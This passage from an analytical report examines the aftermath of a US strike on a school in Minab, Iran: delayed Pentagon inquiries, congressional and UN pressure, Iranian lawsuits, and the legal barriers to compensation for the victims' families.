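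The Pentagon released its Kunduz investigation just under seven months after that attack. The Minab inquiry passed that point in late September. The long history behind the mistake could justify a late final report, but the military could still have published the basic facts of the strike, as it did in the Kabul case.

### The delayed intelligence review

By early July, more than four months after the strike, nobody had asked the DIA to carry out the third phase of a battle damage assessment, the full intelligence review. CNN's sources called its absence unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

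One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry, which is a reasonable concern because the DIA itself may have contributed to the mistake.

Another source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The DIA carried out a third-phase assessment of those strikes without waiting for a request from CENTCOM. Journalists learned that the assessment contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the White House and Hegseth were angry with the agency's leaders. The DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

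Both explanations could be true. The second comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits how CENTCOM handled the rest of the evidence. According to The Jerusalem Post, CENTCOM "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with the service members involved and let only a few officers see it. Investigators often restrict witness statements, partly so witnesses don't influence one another. But commanders were still attacking Iran, and a warning about old target records could have helped them avoid another mistake. CENTCOM could have circulated such a warning without sharing anyone's testimony.

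### What Congress has done

In March, 46 senators and about 120 House members signed letters about the strike. The BBC later reported that the Pentagon did not say in its replies to members of Congress that year whether American forces were responsible.

On 13 July, a second group of more than two dozen senators made more specific demands. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, led the group, which included Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that the senators wanted the military to finish its investigation and brief Congress. They asked Hegseth and Admiral Cooper for an unclassified version of the findings that the public could read and a plan listing specific changes to prevent another such strike, and gave the administration a week.

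The request for an unclassified version responded to some members' fear that the Pentagon would complete the report and then classify it, so that they could read it but not discuss it publicly. The senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". The Pentagon replied through the press that the investigation was continuing, and the deadline passed without a release. Senator Kaine sent Hegseth his own questions about the target list on 24 July.

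Letters like these do not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Republicans held the majority in both chambers in 2026, so the Democrats could not issue one alone. Congress can also withhold defence money, as it did in December 2025, when it held back part of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over footage of American strikes on boats. There is no sign that it has done anything similar over Minab.

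On 9 November, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles concerns Minab. The resolution is unusual because Massie is a Republican, but it is very unlikely to remove Hegseth. A majority of the House would have to approve an article, and two thirds of the senators present would then have to convict. No vote had been reported by early December. The resolution expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though a member could reintroduce it in the next one.

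In a criminal trial, prosecutors would need evidence of what Hegseth knew about the school, and none is public. Members of Congress could impeach him over the cuts to civilian-protection staff, or for withholding the inquiry's findings, without showing that he had any part in choosing the target.

### Pressure from the UN and Iran

In July, UN human rights experts issued a statement about the delay. They can investigate and publicise abuses, but they cannot make a government hand over evidence. The UN fact-finding mission, which made a war crime finding in September, has the same limits. It also cannot prosecute anyone or award compensation.

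About five months after the strike, Iran's mission to the UN in Geneva renewed its demand for reparations, according to News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*. In October, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, visited the school and said Iran had gathered evidence and was pursuing the case through international bodies and foreign courts, according to Voice of Vienna's *Iran says Minab school case goes to international courts* (2026), which cited the Mehr news agency.

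In November, Iran's vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and that it had filed some lawsuits and was still registering others. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarized Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which names neither the European countries nor the courts. Without a court, a case number or a named defendant, nobody can check the claim. Ansari's remarks also leave open whether these are civil suits for damages or requests for criminal prosecution, which face different obstacles.

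### The families' lawsuit in Tehran

Iranian state media have given much more detail about a lawsuit inside Iran. Hassan Abdolianpour, who heads the judiciary's centre for lawyers and official experts, announced in June that lawyers had filed a case against the US government on behalf of the victims' families, according to *Lawsuit filed on behalf of families of Minab victims against US* (2026), an article posted on a blog. Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) described social media reactions in early December to "the filing of a lawsuit". This was probably the same case, which had reached court less than two weeks earlier.

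The fullest account of the families' lawsuit comes from Al-Alam (2026), an Arabic-language channel owned by the Iranian state. They are suing the US government, its president and Israeli leaders in Branch 55 of a Tehran court that hears international claims. They want compensation for material losses and suffering, as well as punitive damages. The first hearing took place on 24 November before Judge Hosseinzadeh. The audience included bereaved families, eyewitnesses, the judiciary's spokesman and, according to the channel, lawyers from dozens of countries. Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) also reported that families described the attack to the court.

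No independent report of the hearing has appeared. Al-Alam's description of the parties and the legal arguments is probably reliable, since it quotes the judge at length, but its figures are unreliable. The judge used the outdated toll of 168, which included teachers, while the end of the same article gives 168 pupils and another 14 teachers.

Hosseinzadeh gave several grounds for hearing the case. Iran's constitution gives everyone the right to go to court, and an Iranian law requires the government to pursue compensation for harm caused by American actions. The judge also cited the right to life and security in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that both countries have joined. The United States has long argued that the covenant does not apply to its actions outside its territory.

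The most important argument was about immunity. A state normally cannot be sued in another state's courts, especially over the acts of its armed forces. Hosseinzadeh said Iran could disregard US immunity because the United States had repeatedly violated the immunity of Iranian officials. The complaint has some basis, because American law has let victims sue countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism since 1996, and American courts have ordered Iran to pay billions of dollars. But courts elsewhere need not accept that one breach of immunity permits another, and the United States is very unlikely to accept it.

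An earlier case suggests what will happen next. In September 2021, Branch 55 held the first hearing in a suit against the US government by relatives of murdered Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran International's *The trial of the family of "nuclear scientists" killed in Iran* (2021) reported that some jurists had already said nobody could enforce a ruling. An Iranian court later ordered the United States to pay such families more than $4 billion, a decision that Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Orders US to Pay Compensation for Slain Nuke Scientists* called "largely symbolic".

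Abdolianpour disputes that such rulings are only symbolic. In Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), he said Iranian courts had awarded more than $290 billion against the United States and that Iran had enforced some of the judgments. He also linked the judgments to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz and mentioned the seizure of vessels. Iran could conceivably seize a ship and call it payment, which would give the state leverage, but the families might never receive the money.

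The Iranian state has its own interest in the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Minab families set up a memorial in Tehran in July during the funeral of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had also died on the first day of the war. The families' grief and their claim for compensation are real, but a court whose hearing is also a state occasion is unlikely to examine awkward questions, such as why officials kept a school open beside a naval base.

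### What stands in the way of a case abroad?

A suit in an American court would probably fail before a judge considered what happened at the school. The US government can be sued only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by government employees, but it excludes claims that arise from combat activities in wartime or in a foreign country, and both exclusions apply to Minab.

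Iranian families have faced this obstacle before. Relatives of some of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's weapons system. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. The ruling protected the companies as well as the government, so it would also be a problem for anyone who tried to sue Palantir over Maven.

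American judges also avoid second-guessing the choice of military targets. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the attack was justified, because it regarded that as a question for the president and Congress. The Minab families would be asking a court to examine a similar kind of mistake.

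State immunity would be an obstacle to a civil suit against the United States in Europe. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries, ruled in 2012 that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The court found that Germany kept its immunity despite the seriousness of the crimes. A European judge would have even less reason to hear a claim about an American attack in Iran, because the attack has no direct connection to Europe.

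A criminal complaint against individuals would have a somewhat better chance, because several European countries can prosecute war crimes committed anywhere. However, a serving president has immunity from foreign criminal courts, and most of the evidence about the officers who approved the strike is in the unpublished inquiry.

The International Criminal Court can also try individuals, but neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The court therefore has no jurisdiction over an American attack in Iran unless the UN Security Council refers the case, which the United States could veto, or Iran accepts the court's authority. Iran can do this for past events without joining, as Ukraine did after the violence in Kyiv in 2013 and 2014. Ansari said Tehran was considering taking the case to the court.

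Accepting the court's jurisdiction would carry risks for Iran's leaders. Iran might be able to accept it only from 28 February, which would exclude its killing of protesters in January. But it could not limit the court to American crimes, so prosecutors could also examine Iran's conduct during the war. Any case over Minab would still have to meet the court's strict test of intent.

### Could the families still receive compensation?

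The US government can pay victims without losing a case or admitting fault. The military calls this an ex gratia payment. After the Kunduz attack, it offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Paying families in Iran would be more complicated because the two countries have no diplomatic relations and US sanctions restrict money transfers. The US government can make exceptions to those sanctions.

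The subtitle of *The 11:30 Crime; the Minab Wound*, the Iranian foreign ministry's legal report on the strike, links the school to a larger precedent, the 1988 airliner attack. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner in 1989, relying partly on a 1955 friendship treaty. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim, but did not accept legal liability.

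Iran can no longer use the same treaty to bring a case over Minab, because the United States announced its withdrawal in 2018. A payment would therefore depend on negotiations between the two governments. The airliner settlement took more than seven years, even though the United States acknowledged the same day that it had shot down the plane.
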